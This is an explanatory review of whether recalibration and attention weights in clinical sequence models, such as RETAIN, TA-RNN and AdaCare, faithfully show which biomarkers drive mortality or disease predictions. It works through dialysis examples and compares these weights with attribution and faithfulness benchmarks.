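# Do Feature-Reweighting Weights in Clinical Sequence Models Explain Which Biomarkers Drive a Prediction?

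## What a recalibration weight is and what it is asked to explain

For about a decade, researchers have trained neural networks on the long series of laboratory results collected by hospitals and dialysis clinics to predict which patients will die or deteriorate. Such a network, called a clinical sequence model, takes a patient's visits in time order and returns the probability of some outcome at each visit. Doctors usually want to know why the model gave that probability. Some designers therefore add a small layer that multiplies each biomarker (a measured quantity in the record, such as serum albumin or diastolic blood pressure) by a number between zero and one, called its recalibration weight, and they show the doctor these weights. A doctor who sees a high weight on albumin next to a high predicted risk may conclude that albumin drove the prediction. Whether that conclusion is right depends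 on how the layer works and on what "drove" means.

A hypothetical 66-year-old woman is on peritoneal dialysis, a treatment in which fluid run into the abdomen draws out waste that her kidneys no longer clear. Her record is modeled on the cohort in *Mortality Prediction with Adaptive Feature Importance Recalibration for Peritoneal Dialysis Patients* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2023). That cohort has 656 patients from a Beijing hospital, with about 20 visits each, about 2.7 months apart. Each visit has slots for 16 measurements. The task is to predict at each visit whether the patient will die within the next year. Of the 12,000 visits with a known outcome, 1,196 were followed by death within a year.

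No single test can show whether a patient will die within a year. Albumin, for example, averaged 33.8 grams per litre at visits followed by death within a year and 37.9 at the others, but the standard deviation within each group was over 4, so the two groups overlap heavily. A quarter of the albumin values were missing, and Ma and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's most recent earlier result, so the weight on albumin at a given visit may apply to a result from months earlier.

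A common way to handle such a series is a recurrent network, which processes the visits one by one and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each visit to the next. The variety that matters here is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, devised for translating text. At each step the unit computes a candidate state from the new input and the old state, and then mixes the two:

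new state = u × old state + (1 − u) × candidate

The network computes the update gate, u, at every step. When u is near one, the network keeps the old information, and when u is near zero, it replaces that information with the candidate. The reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. After the last visit, a final layer turns the state into a probability. The state at our patient's twentieth visit can still contain some information from her albumin result at the third, and a weight on the twentieth result does not reflect that information.

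### How the layer computes its weights

The layer came from image recognition. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced it to make image classifiers more accurate. Such a classifier turns a picture into a stack of maps, or channels, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. Their squeeze-and-excitation block begins by averaging each channel over the whole picture, which leaves one number per channel; this is the "squeeze". A first fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) compresses the list of averages, in the standard version to a sixteenth of its length, and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU. A second fully connected layer expands the short list back to one score per channel. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), squashes each score into the range between zero and one, and the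 block multiplies each channel by the result. In symbols, with z for the list of averages, W₁ and W₂ for the learned coefficients of the two layers, and xᵢ for the i-th channel:

s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z)), and then new xᵢ = sᵢ × xᵢ

Each biomarker in a laboratory record already has a single value per visit, so the averaging step used for images is unnecessary. Suppose the dialysis model uses only three biomarkers, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. Our patient has albumin at −1, diastolic pressure at −0.5 and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, at +0.5. Suppose also that the compressed list has one entry, calculated by doubling the C-reactive protein value and subtracting the albumin value, which gives 2 × 0.5 − (−1) = 2. If the second layer multiplies that entry by 1, −1 and 0.75, the scores are 2, −2 and 1.5, and the sigmoid turns them into weights of 0.88,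 0.12 and 0.82. Multiplying the biomarker values by these weights gives −0.88, −0.06 and +0.41, which are passed to the GRU.

Even in this toy example, a doctor who sees a weight of 0.88 on albumin cannot tell whether albumin raised or lowered the predicted risk, because the weight has no sign. Each weight also depends on all the inputs, which a display of weights does not show. If C-reactive protein rises to +1 while albumin stays the same, the albumin weight rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

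Sigmoid weights do not have to share a fixed total, however. Hu and colleagues wanted this, since several channels may deserve emphasis at once. Most attention weights, the ones a network uses to average several representations into one, behave differently. They usually come from the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the weights add up to one and none ever reaches zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative that does produce zeros. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold τ from every score and cuts off whatever falls below zero:

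sparsemaxᵢ = max(0, scoreᵢ − τ), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to one

The table shows the results of all three functions for our patient's original scores, and again with only the C-reactive protein score raised from 1.5 to 3.

| Function | Albumin | Diastolic pressure | C-reactive protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, before | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Sigmoid, after | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
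| Softmax, before | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Softmax, after | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Sparsemax, before | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparsemax, after | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Albumin's own score stays at 2 throughout, but its weight falls by more than half under softmax and to zero under sparsemax because another biomarker's share of the total has grown. A softmax or sparsemax weight may therefore fall for reasons unrelated to its own biomarker.

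Martins and Astudillo hoped that exact zeros would make models easier to interpret by picking out the variables that might bear on a decision. That hope is reasonable for ordinary attention, but in a squeeze-and-excitation block, a biomarker with a weight of zero has still helped to set the other biomarkers' weights. In the example, albumin enters the compressed list whatever multiplier it later receives. A zero weight stops a biomarker's value from going further along this path, but the prediction can still depend on that value.

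### What the weights looked like in image networks

"Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks", which introduced the block, examined its weights only to get some idea of what the block was doing. The paper used a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared four unlike classes: goldfish, pug, plane and cliff. For each class, it averaged each channel's weight over 50 images, using 50 channels at several depths.

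Near the input, the average weights for the four classes were almost the same. Deeper in, they diverged, so that a channel could receive a high weight for goldfish and a low one for planes, and weights also varied between images of the same class. One would want an explanation of a particular case to vary in this way. In the last stage, however, this variation largely disappeared. Most of the weights in one block were close to one, and in the final block the pattern was again similar across classes, apart from a modest change of scale. Hu and colleagues concluded that these late blocks did little recalibrating, which fitted their finding that removing all the blocks of the last stage reduced accuracy only slightly.

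A weight that has saturated near one carries no information about what the network uses. Suppose the weights in the dialysis model are 0.99 for albumin, 0.98 for sodium and 0.97 for potassium, for nearly every patient. The layer then barely changes the values passing through it, so deleting it would hardly change a prediction. The weights could be the same even if later layers ignored albumin completely and relied on potassium.

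Any weight that stays constant from patient to patient has the same problem, even if it isn't close to one, because the next layer multiplies the weighted value by its own coefficient. A weight of 0.5 followed by a coefficient of 4 gives the same result as a weight of 1 followed by a coefficient of 2. The doctor would see albumin at "half importance" in one model and "full importance" in the other, even though the two models would make identical predictions. Variation in a weight between patients can carry information, but its level can't be interpreted without the coefficients that follow.

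Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid partly for accuracy. The 50-layer network misclassified 22.28 per cent of test images with sigmoid blocks, 23.30 per cent without the blocks, and 23.47 per cent with ReLU in place of the sigmoid. Interpretability played no part in the choice. However, they called the weights "feature importance values" in their closing paragraph, and suggested that the values might help with pruning, which removes channels a network can do without.

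Pruning is a useful test of how well weights rank channels, because a bad ranking lowers accuracy. Yamamoto and Maeno (2018), in *PCAS*, attached small weighting modules to a trained image network and trained the modules while keeping the original network fixed. They then averaged each channel's weight over the training data and removed the channels with the lowest averages. They argued that independent sigmoid weights separate channels poorly here, because the original network is already close to its best and the safest setting is a weight near one for nearly every channel. They used softmax instead, to force the channels to compete. On a small image benchmark, networks pruned by squeeze-and-excitation weights performed worse than networks pruned by the PCAS modules.

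It is less clear how far this applies to sigmoids in general. Their modules differed from the squeeze-and-excitation block in more than the softmax, so the comparison does not isolate the softmax's effect. The argument about weights near one also depends on the network being already trained, whereas a clinical model normally learns its recalibration weights together with everything else. Yamamoto and Maeno partly address this second concern, since their results were not very different when they trained the rest of the network alongside the squeeze-and-excitation modules. Both papers studied channels in image classifiers, so they do not show that weights on laboratory values saturate in a dialysis model, but they do give a reason to check before displaying the weights.

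### Three questions about the same number

Medical researchers gave the block a new use, explaining a model's predictions. *AdaCare* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to laboratory values and gave an example of the intended benefit: if the model raises an alarm with creatinine and urea as its key factors, the physician knows to check the patient for the wider effects of kidney failure. For this to work, the model must have relied on creatinine and urea, the physician must find the explanation believable enough to act on, and the action must help the patient. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others.

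Faithfulness concerns only the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's prediction depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction applies here too. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. Doctors who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one.

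Recalibration weights are part of the model's computation. The weight of 0.88 actually multiplied our patient's albumin, whereas a separate explanation method has to reconstruct from outside what a network did. This is why such layers are called "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this label is a claim that needs testing. A number can take part in a computation without summarising it. One test they draw from the literature is whether a method gives the same explanation for two models that make the same predictions. Recalibration weights fail this test for the pair of models above, where the weights are 0.5 and 1. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against making too much of a single failure, because every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong in some cases. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

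Plausibility also matters, but it can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached any answer. Similarly, a nephrologist may accept a list with albumin at the top because they expect to see it there.

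The effect on the patient is what would happen to the outcome if treatment changed the biomarker. Ma, Gao and colleagues note that low and falling albumin often goes with inflammation and fluid overload. An albumin infusion would raise our patient's laboratory value, and a model that relied on albumin might well lower her predicted risk, but the inflammation would continue. Her doctor could have a perfectly faithful explanation of the prediction and still be wrong to treat the albumin value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, that most methods for explaining models measure associations, and that the results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

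### Measuring contributions and faithfulness

To check a weight one needs something to compare it with. The natural candidate is the biomarker's contribution, the signed amount that it adds to the model's output score. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give it in one line:

contribution of biomarker i = coefficientᵢ × (valueᵢ − average valueᵢ)

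Suppose the coefficient for albumin is −0.2 per gram per litre and the average albumin is 37.5 grams per litre. Our patient's albumin is 33.8, which contributes +0.74 to her risk score. With the same coefficient, albumin contributes −0.74 for a patient at 41.2 and nothing for one at 37.5.

In a network the effect of one biomarker depends on the others, so the contribution depends on the order in which one adds them. Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee took over from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over every possible order:

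Shapley valueᵢ = average over all orders of [score with i and everything before it − score with only what came before]

Sixteen biomarkers at one visit have 65,536 subsets to evaluate. Twenty visits produce too many subsets for an exact calculation, so in practice researchers evaluate a sample of them.

Integrated gradients take another route. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes, and taken only at the patient's actual values it can miss a great deal. Suppose risk climbs as albumin drops to one standard deviation below average and stays level from there on. For a patient two standard deviations below, the gradient is zero, as if albumin had played no part. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ (an average patient, say) to the actual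 input x:

integrated gradientᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from zero at the reference to one at the patient. In the example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, and the distance is 2, so albumin receives the full change of 1. In general, the contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the patient and the reference. Any two networks that compute the same function also give the same contributions, though their recalibration weights can differ.

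Neither method is a gold standard. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two disagree on a function as simple as the minimum of two numbers. When the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole change to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Results also depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey calculate integrated gradients for the product of two inputs that both equal 1. They get one half for each input from a reference of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a reference of (1, 0). Both results are correct for the reference used. So a weight's disagreement with one of these methods does not by itself show that the weight is wrong.

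A more direct approach is to remove biomarkers and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures:

comprehensiveness = probability with everything − probability without the top-rated features

sufficiency = probability with everything − probability with only the top-rated features

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.40 for our patient, and albumin and C-reactive protein rank highest in the explanation. If the predicted risk falls to 0.15 without those two, comprehensiveness is 0.25. If it is 0.36 with only those two, sufficiency is 0.04. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top half, to avoid depending on one.

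Their results also show that the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one. On film reviews, attention weights matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, with agreement scores of 0.42 and 0.28. (LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered inputs.) But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.19 against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores.

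Removing an input can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out for images that the output may change simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the network's training data. Unlike a word in a review, a blood pressure can't just be deleted and has to be replaced with another value. If the replacement is the average, a patient with a systolic pressure of 85 might end up with a diastolic pressure of 78, a combination that rarely occurs in the training data. The fall in predicted risk would then partly reflect how unusual that combination is.

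## RETAIN: attention weights turned into contributions

A network whose output is a plain sum, with one term for each value in the record, avoids the difficulties of removing inputs. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) comes close to this design. Its recurrent networks only produce weights, and the patient's data reach the output through multiplication and addition. Anyone with the model's coefficients can therefore calculate how much each value added to the score. Later papers on clinical sequence models used RETAIN as a standard of comparison, including *AdaCare*, which reported higher accuracy.

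### From visits to a score

RETAIN first turns each visit into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the visit. It multiplies each input by its own learned column of numbers and adds up the results. In the version that Choi and colleagues trained to predict heart failure, the embedding had 128 entries, or dimensions. The inputs were codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, each set to 1 if it appeared at the visit and 0 otherwise.

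Two recurrent networks then read the embeddings. One gives each visit j a single score, and a softmax turns these scores into visit weights, αⱼ. The other gives each visit a whole list of weights, βⱼ, with one entry per embedding dimension. These entries come from the tanh function and lie between −1 and 1, so they can reverse the sign of what they multiply. With vⱼ for the embedding of visit j, w for the coefficients of the last layer and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the rest of the model is:

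context = sum over visits of αⱼ × (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

score = w · context + b

A sigmoid turns the score into a probability. In RETAIN, an albumin result from the third visit enters the sum directly, whereas in an ordinary GRU it reaches the twentieth visit only through seventeen updates of the hidden state.

Both recurrent networks read the record backwards, from the current visit to the first. Choi and colleagues compare this to a physician who starts from the present complaint and works back through the file, but they also wanted the weights to be able to change with every new prediction. If the networks read forwards, the first visit's β weights and its score before the softmax would depend on that visit alone, so they would be the same whether the model was predicting at visit 2 or visit 20. Networks that read backwards process all the later visits before they reach the first, so its weights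 can take those visits into account. Recent visits also tend to deserve more attention, and a network reading forwards would have to keep raising its scores to achieve this, which can become numerically unstable in a long record.

The restriction barely reduced accuracy. On records of 3,884 heart-failure patients and 28,903 controls from the American health system Sutter Health, RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary two-layer GRU and 0.790 for logistic regression. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random control.

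### Why the weights alone do not give the answer

Since each embedding is a sum of columns, the score can be regrouped by input. Writing Eₖ for the column that belongs to biomarker k, and xⱼₖ for its value at visit j:

contribution of k at visit j = αⱼ × [w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] × xⱼₖ

All the contributions plus the constant b add up exactly to the score.

Choi and colleagues point out that α alone identifies the influential visit but not what made it influential. The β weights don't identify the responsible biomarkers either, because they belong to embedding dimensions, and each dimension can mix all the biomarkers. Suppose albumin enters one dimension with a coefficient of +1 and another with −1, both dimensions have a β of 0.8, and the last layer adds them with equal coefficients. Albumin's two contributions then cancel, so it has no effect on the prediction even though both dimensions are heavily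 weighted.

Weights and contributions can disagree even in the simplest case, where every biomarker has its own dimension. An example is the dialysis patient's latest visit, with the same three values as before and a visit weight of 0.5. The other numbers are invented.

| Biomarker | Value | β weight | Last-layer coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diastolic pressure | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.045 |
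| C-reactive protein | +0.5 | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.075 |
| Albumin | −1 | 0.3 | −2 | +0.30 |

A doctor who saw the weights would look at diastolic pressure first and albumin last. Ranking by contribution reverses that order, and albumin contributes four times as much as C-reactive protein. If albumin were one standard deviation above average and the weights stayed the same, it would contribute −0.30. The final multiplication, by the input value, made no difference in the heart-failure model because a recorded code always has the value 1. Choi and colleagues note that laboratory results do need this step.

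The formula holds α and β fixed, although both depend on the patient's data. Setting albumin to its average removes albumin's contribution of 0.30 from the score. If that change also lowers the β weight of C-reactive protein from 0.6 to 0.2, the score falls by another 0.05, for a total of 0.35. A RETAIN contribution is therefore an exact term in the sum that produced the score, but only a rough guide to how the score would change if a value changed. An exactly average albumin value always has a contribution of zero, even if it altered the weights on everything else.

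An example in the original paper illustrates this dependence. Choi and colleagues examined a patient who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally heart failure. The skin codes contributed little and the heart codes a lot, as a cardiologist would expect. They then added two kinds of drug for irregular heartbeat to the later part of the record. The drugs contributed negatively, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7 to 21.7 per cent. The contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, even though those codes were unchanged.

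They inferred from this experiment that proper medication can help to reduce the patient's risk of heart failure. The experiment can't support that inference, because they edited the patient's record without changing the treatment, and the model had learned only how often people with such drugs on file were later diagnosed. The edit is good evidence about the model, but not about the effect of medication on the patient.

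One patient is also a small sample, even for judging plausibility. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared RETAIN's selections with variables that clinicians had marked as meaningful in intensive-care records. RETAIN selected 75 per cent of the variables the clinicians had marked and left out 68 per cent of the others. A variant that also estimates the uncertainty of each weight selected 87 per cent and left out 82 per cent.

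In one case described by Heo and colleagues, a patient had just gone onto a ventilator and their score on a consciousness scale had dropped from 15 to 10, but RETAIN emphasised blood pressures that were within the normal range. Heo and colleagues treat this as a mistake in the attention, perhaps due to overfitting. The attention may instead have accurately shown that the model relied on the wrong measurements, in which case a doctor would be better off seeing it than a more sensible list. We can't determine which explanation is right by checking whether clinicians agree with the attention.

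### TA-RNN: averaged weights checked against the literature

*TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) follows RETAIN in using one set of weights over visits and one over features, but it presents the weights themselves as the explanation instead of using RETAIN's contribution formula. Its feature weights pass through a softmax, so, like recalibration weights, they have no sign. The weighted sum then goes through another layer with a ReLU, so the output is no longer a simple sum of terms and can't be regrouped as in RETAIN. Before weighting the features, the model also adds to them a code for the time since the previous visit, so each weight multiplies a mixture of a measurement and a time signal.

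The main task was to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would have Alzheimer's disease at their next visit, using data from 1,169 patients in a large American research cohort. For the version that reads six visits, Al Olaimat and Bozdag averaged the feature weights across visits. The four measures with the highest averages were two standard dementia scales (CDRSB and MMSE), a word-learning test and a questionnaire about everyday activities. The researchers wrote that these had the most substantial influence on the predictions and that this agreed with earlier publications.

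Such a check can catch a gross failure, such as the highest weight falling on a feature with no known link to dementia. Passing it shows much less, because any feature ranking that favoured well-known predictors would pass, whether or not it reflected what this network did. The four measures overlap, so the model could give one a high weight and take most of its information from another. One of the publications cited in support describes an earlier prediction model by Al Olaimat and others, and agreement with it mostly confirms which measures predict Alzheimer's disease in this sort of data.

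Averages also hide differences between patients, and a doctor needs to explain the prediction for an individual patient. A feature with a weight of 0.9 in one patient in ten and 0.1 in the rest averages 0.18. It would rank below a feature with a weight of 0.2 in every patient, even though it dominates the weights in one patient in ten.

The model's accuracy doesn't show that the weights are trustworthy either. Al Olaimat and Bozdag retrained the six-visit model without any attention and got an F2 score of 0.905, against 0.901 with attention. (F2 measures accuracy, with extra weight on catching true cases.) The difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the network could evidently make good use of the features without the attention weights.

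The TA-RNN paper directly compares its model with RETAIN only on accuracy, in predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. The AUCs were 0.733 and 0.731. These data would have been poorly suited to comparing explanations, since 70 per cent of the patients had just two visits. RETAIN's developers warn in the instructions for its code (copy hosted on uithub) that its interpretations on this database are "not super clear" for the same reason.

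### Tests with known answers

With simulated data, researchers can decide in advance which input matters and then see whether an explanation finds it. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, did this for several methods, with RETAIN among the baselines. Their own method, FIT, asks how much of the latest change in a prediction one new measurement can account for:

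importance = D(prediction now, prediction one step ago) − D(prediction now, prediction with only this new measurement)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a new albumin result alone reproduces the current prediction, the second term is zero and albumin is credited with the whole change.

They built three tests, each with three input series. In the "spike" test, the outcome switches on at the first spike in one particular series. In the "state" test, a hidden state determines which series controls the outcome, and the correct answer is the controlling series at the moment the state changes. The "switch-feature" test is a harder version with three states. The table gives the AUROC for identifying the correct inputs (guessing scores 0.5), followed by the AUPRC.

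| Test | FIT | Integrated gradients | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.968 / 0.866 | 0.926 / 0.671 | 0.249 / 0.001 |
| State | 0.798 / 0.171 | 0.565 / 0.041 | 0.510 / 0.031 |
| Switch-feature | 0.720 / 0.159 | 0.545 / 0.045 | 0.521 / 0.034 |

RETAIN did worse than guessing on the spike dataset and barely better than guessing on the other two. On MIMIC-III, where nobody knows which observations drive the prediction, Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the highest-rated 5 per cent of observations with earlier measurements and recorded how much the AUROC of a mortality model fell. It fell by 0.046 with FIT's ratings and by 0.020 with RETAIN's, the smallest drop of the eight methods. They did not run RETAIN on a second hospital task, predicting treatments, because that task has several outcomes at once.

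The state test is less damaging than its scores suggest. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that attention and gradient methods found the right series in each state but kept rating it important for as long as the state lasted. They counted this as an error because their test treated only the moment of change as correct, which is also what FIT's formula looks for. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, objected that one series controls the outcome at every time step, and they rescored a similar test to count that series as correct throughout. FIT lost its lead, with a precision of 0.44 (the share of highlighted inputs that matter, averaged over cut-offs). RETAIN still had the lowest precision, 0.42, and integrated gradients scored 0.56. Their own method, DynaMask, scored highest, at 0.88. It searches for a mask, a grid of numbers between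 zero and one, that blurs as much of the record as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged.

These rankings changed when Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, repeated the test after finding problems in the earlier code. RETAIN's precision rose to 0.645, ahead of FIT at 0.421, while the precision of integrated gradients rose to 0.918. RETAIN now came last on recall, the share of important inputs that a method finds, with 0.334.

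A more basic problem with RETAIN's scores is that its weights exist only inside a RETAIN model, which has to be trained separately, whereas integrated gradients, FIT and DynaMask can all explain an existing network. In the tests by Crabbé and van der Schaar and by Enguehard, the network to be explained was a GRU. A low score there may mean that RETAIN's explanation misdescribes RETAIN, but it may also mean that RETAIN learned the task badly, or learned it well but in a different way from the GRU. A proper test of faithfulness would remove the inputs with the largest RETAIN contributions and measure the change in RETAIN's own prediction.

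The hospital results are also hard to interpret because the established methods scored so close together. Enguehard masked 20 per cent of each MIMIC-III record by replacing values with the patient's own average over the two days. RETAIN's comprehensiveness was −0.004, the worst in the comparison, but all eight established methods scored within 0.004 of zero. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly vary over two days, so the patient's average preserves most of the information the mask is meant to remove. His own method, ExtremalMask, which learns the replacement values together with the mask, reached 0.015.

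### The circulatory-failure study

Intensive care also produces records that RETAIN was not designed for. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses HiRID, a set of intensive-care records with a value for every five minutes. A seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps and 231 features. The task is to predict at every step whether circulatory failure will begin within twelve hours. Circulatory failure here means high blood lactate together with either low blood pressure or drugs that support the circulation.

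They trained a small transformer-type network, CrossFormer, on 23,643 stays and prevented each prediction from using later measurements. It reached an AUPRC of 0.68, compared with 0.35 for a standard transformer. They then applied 14 explanation methods to two patients, each with a complete week of data and more than one period of failure, and judged the heat maps by eye. They looked for explanations that changed little from one five-minute step to the next, showed how risk built up before the onset, and assigned no importance to future measurements.

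RETAIN's ratings were smooth over time and followed the sequence of the patient's data, but their narrow range made it hard to tell more important features from less important ones. Yadav and Subbian give no figures for this range. High ratings mostly appeared after the failure had begun, when nearly all the features received them. A doctor would learn from these ratings that the patient had become very ill, but little about why the model predicted the failure.

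The rival methods had faults too:

| Method | Verdict of Yadav and Subbian |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and other gradient or Shapley-based methods | Maps differed sharply between neighbouring steps; nearly all credit went to the current step |
| Removing or shuffling single values | Maps resembled random noise; some credit went to future measurements |
| Temporal integrated gradients | Credit concentrated on one or two features and stayed almost uniform over time |
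| FIT | Abrupt jumps in importance |
| DynaMask and ExtremalMask | Smooth; ratings rose before or close to the onset |

Yadav and Subbian therefore recommend learned masks. Their observations about RETAIN are useful warnings, but their comparison doesn't fully support the recommendation. They say RETAIN's late ratings violate causality, because measurements taken after the onset can't have helped to predict it. But those measurements could have affected predictions at later steps, and RETAIN's single map for the whole stay doesn't separate the predictions. The map probably doesn't describe CrossFormer, since the documentation of the software they used, time_interpret's *Attribution Models*, lists a separate RETAIN network among the models that its explanation methods need.

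The range may be narrow partly because RETAIN's visit weights must add up to one. Over 2,016 steps they average 0.0005, whereas over twenty dialysis visits they would average 0.05. Yadav and Subbian also note that Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN for separate visits, not continuous monitoring. Its behaviour in intensive care is therefore a doubtful guide to how it would behave on the dialysis patient's record.

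Smoothness is also a questionable standard. The explanation should describe the model, whose predictions may change sharply after one new lactate result, even if, as Yadav and Subbian reason, a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes. DynaMask's formula includes an optional penalty for jumps from one step to the next, so a smooth map may reflect the penalty more than the model. The study did not measure whether removing the highlighted values changed the predictions.

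Enguehard's hospital test did measure this for both masks. DynaMask's comprehensiveness was about 0.0002, the same as that of integrated gradients, while ExtremalMask beat every other method. Enguehard acknowledges that neither mask can show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. This is a drawback for doctors, who can get that information from RETAIN's contributions.

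## AdaCare: squeeze-and-excitation weights on laboratory values

RETAIN's contributions have a sign and refer to particular values in the record, but when Ma and colleagues tested it on two sets of patient records, an ordinary GRU was more accurate on both. They designed AdaCare to explain predictions biomarker by biomarker without that loss of accuracy. AdaCare passes each visit to a GRU in two forms: the current laboratory values and a longer list of numbers describing recent changes in them. Each form has its own squeeze-and-excitation block. Only the block for the current values produces weights that correspond to individual biomarkers, and Ma and colleagues base their claims about explanation on those weights.

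### From a laboratory record to a risk

AdaCare describes changes with convolutions. A convolution applies the same small set of coefficients, called a filter, at every point in a series. Each AdaCare filter combines two visits, the current one and the one k visits earlier:

filter output at visit t = sum over biomarkers of (pᵢ × valueᵢ at visit t − k + qᵢ × valueᵢ at visit t)

The network learns p and q, while its designers choose k, the dilation rate. Suppose one filter has k = 3, with p = 1 and q = −1 for albumin and zeros for everything else. This filter measures how far albumin has fallen since three visits ago, regardless of its current level. If our dialysis patient's albumin was average three visits ago and is now one standard deviation below average, the output is 0 − (−1) = 1. If it was already that low three visits ago, the output is zero.

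Ma and colleagues used several time scales because meaningful changes in biomarkers happen at different speeds. In dialysis patients, a slow decline in albumin points to malnutrition, while a sudden rise in C-reactive protein may signal peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining. On the dialysis data they used dilation rates of 1, 2 and 3, which reach back about 3, 5 and 8 months at the average interval of 2.7 months. But the intervals vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.7 months and a maximum of almost 30 months, as Ma and colleagues report in their later paper on the same patients, which introduced the AICare model. The filter formula contains no dates, so a fall over two weeks and a fall over two years can give the same output.

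There are 64 filters for each dilation rate, which makes 192 outputs per visit. AdaCare then computes two sets of weights:

filter weights = σ(U_c · ReLU(W_c · filter outputs))

biomarker weights = σ(U_r · ReLU(W_r · current laboratory values))

On the dialysis data, both blocks compress their input by half, from 16 entries to 8 in the biomarker block and from 192 to 96 in the filter block. AdaCare multiplies each input by its weight, joins the two weighted lists and passes all 208 numbers to a GRU with a 64-entry hidden state.

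The biomarker block takes only the current visit as input, so a patient's history can't affect the biomarker weights. Two patients with identical results today get identical weights, even if albumin has been steady for years in one and has just dropped sharply in the other.

### How much the weights add to accuracy

The dialysis data came from the 656-patient Beijing cohort and covered 13,091 visits between January 2006 and March 2018. According to the AICare paper, the outcome labels leave out visits between one and two years before a death. This makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where a patient eighteen months from death also needs a prediction. Ma and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and averaged the results.

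Their other dataset, from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, had 41,602 patients and 3,431,622 records, or about 82 per patient. Here the task was to predict death within 24 hours, and about 4.2 per cent of records were positive. They cut off the longest stays at 400 records and used dilation rates of 1, 3 and 5. They trained on a single split and resampled the test patients 1,000 times to estimate uncertainty.

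The table gives their results in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against sensitivity (the share of positive visits that the model catches). A random ranking would score about 10 on the dialysis data. The "Min" column gives the highest level that precision and sensitivity can both reach at once.

| Model | Dialysis AUPRC | Dialysis Min | Dialysis AUROC | Intensive care AUPRC | Intensive care Min | Intensive care AUROC |
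|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 27.14 (2.5) | 31.66 (3.0) | 80.66 (1.3) | 27.84 (0.3) | 32.60 (0.4) | 89.83 (0.3) |
| RETAIN | 26.18 (2.1) | 29.98 (3.3) | 79.25 (2.7) | 25.97 (0.4) | 29.00 (0.5) | 87.64 (0.2) |
| Biomarker weights only | 27.66 (2.5) | 30.55 (3.9) | 79.64 (2.8) | 28.11 (0.2) | 32.71 (0.3) | 89.77 (0.3) |
| Convolutions only | 30.77 (2.1) | 33.45 (2.2) | 81.22 (1.2) | 28.37 (0.3) | 33.10 (0.3) | 89.81 (0.2) |
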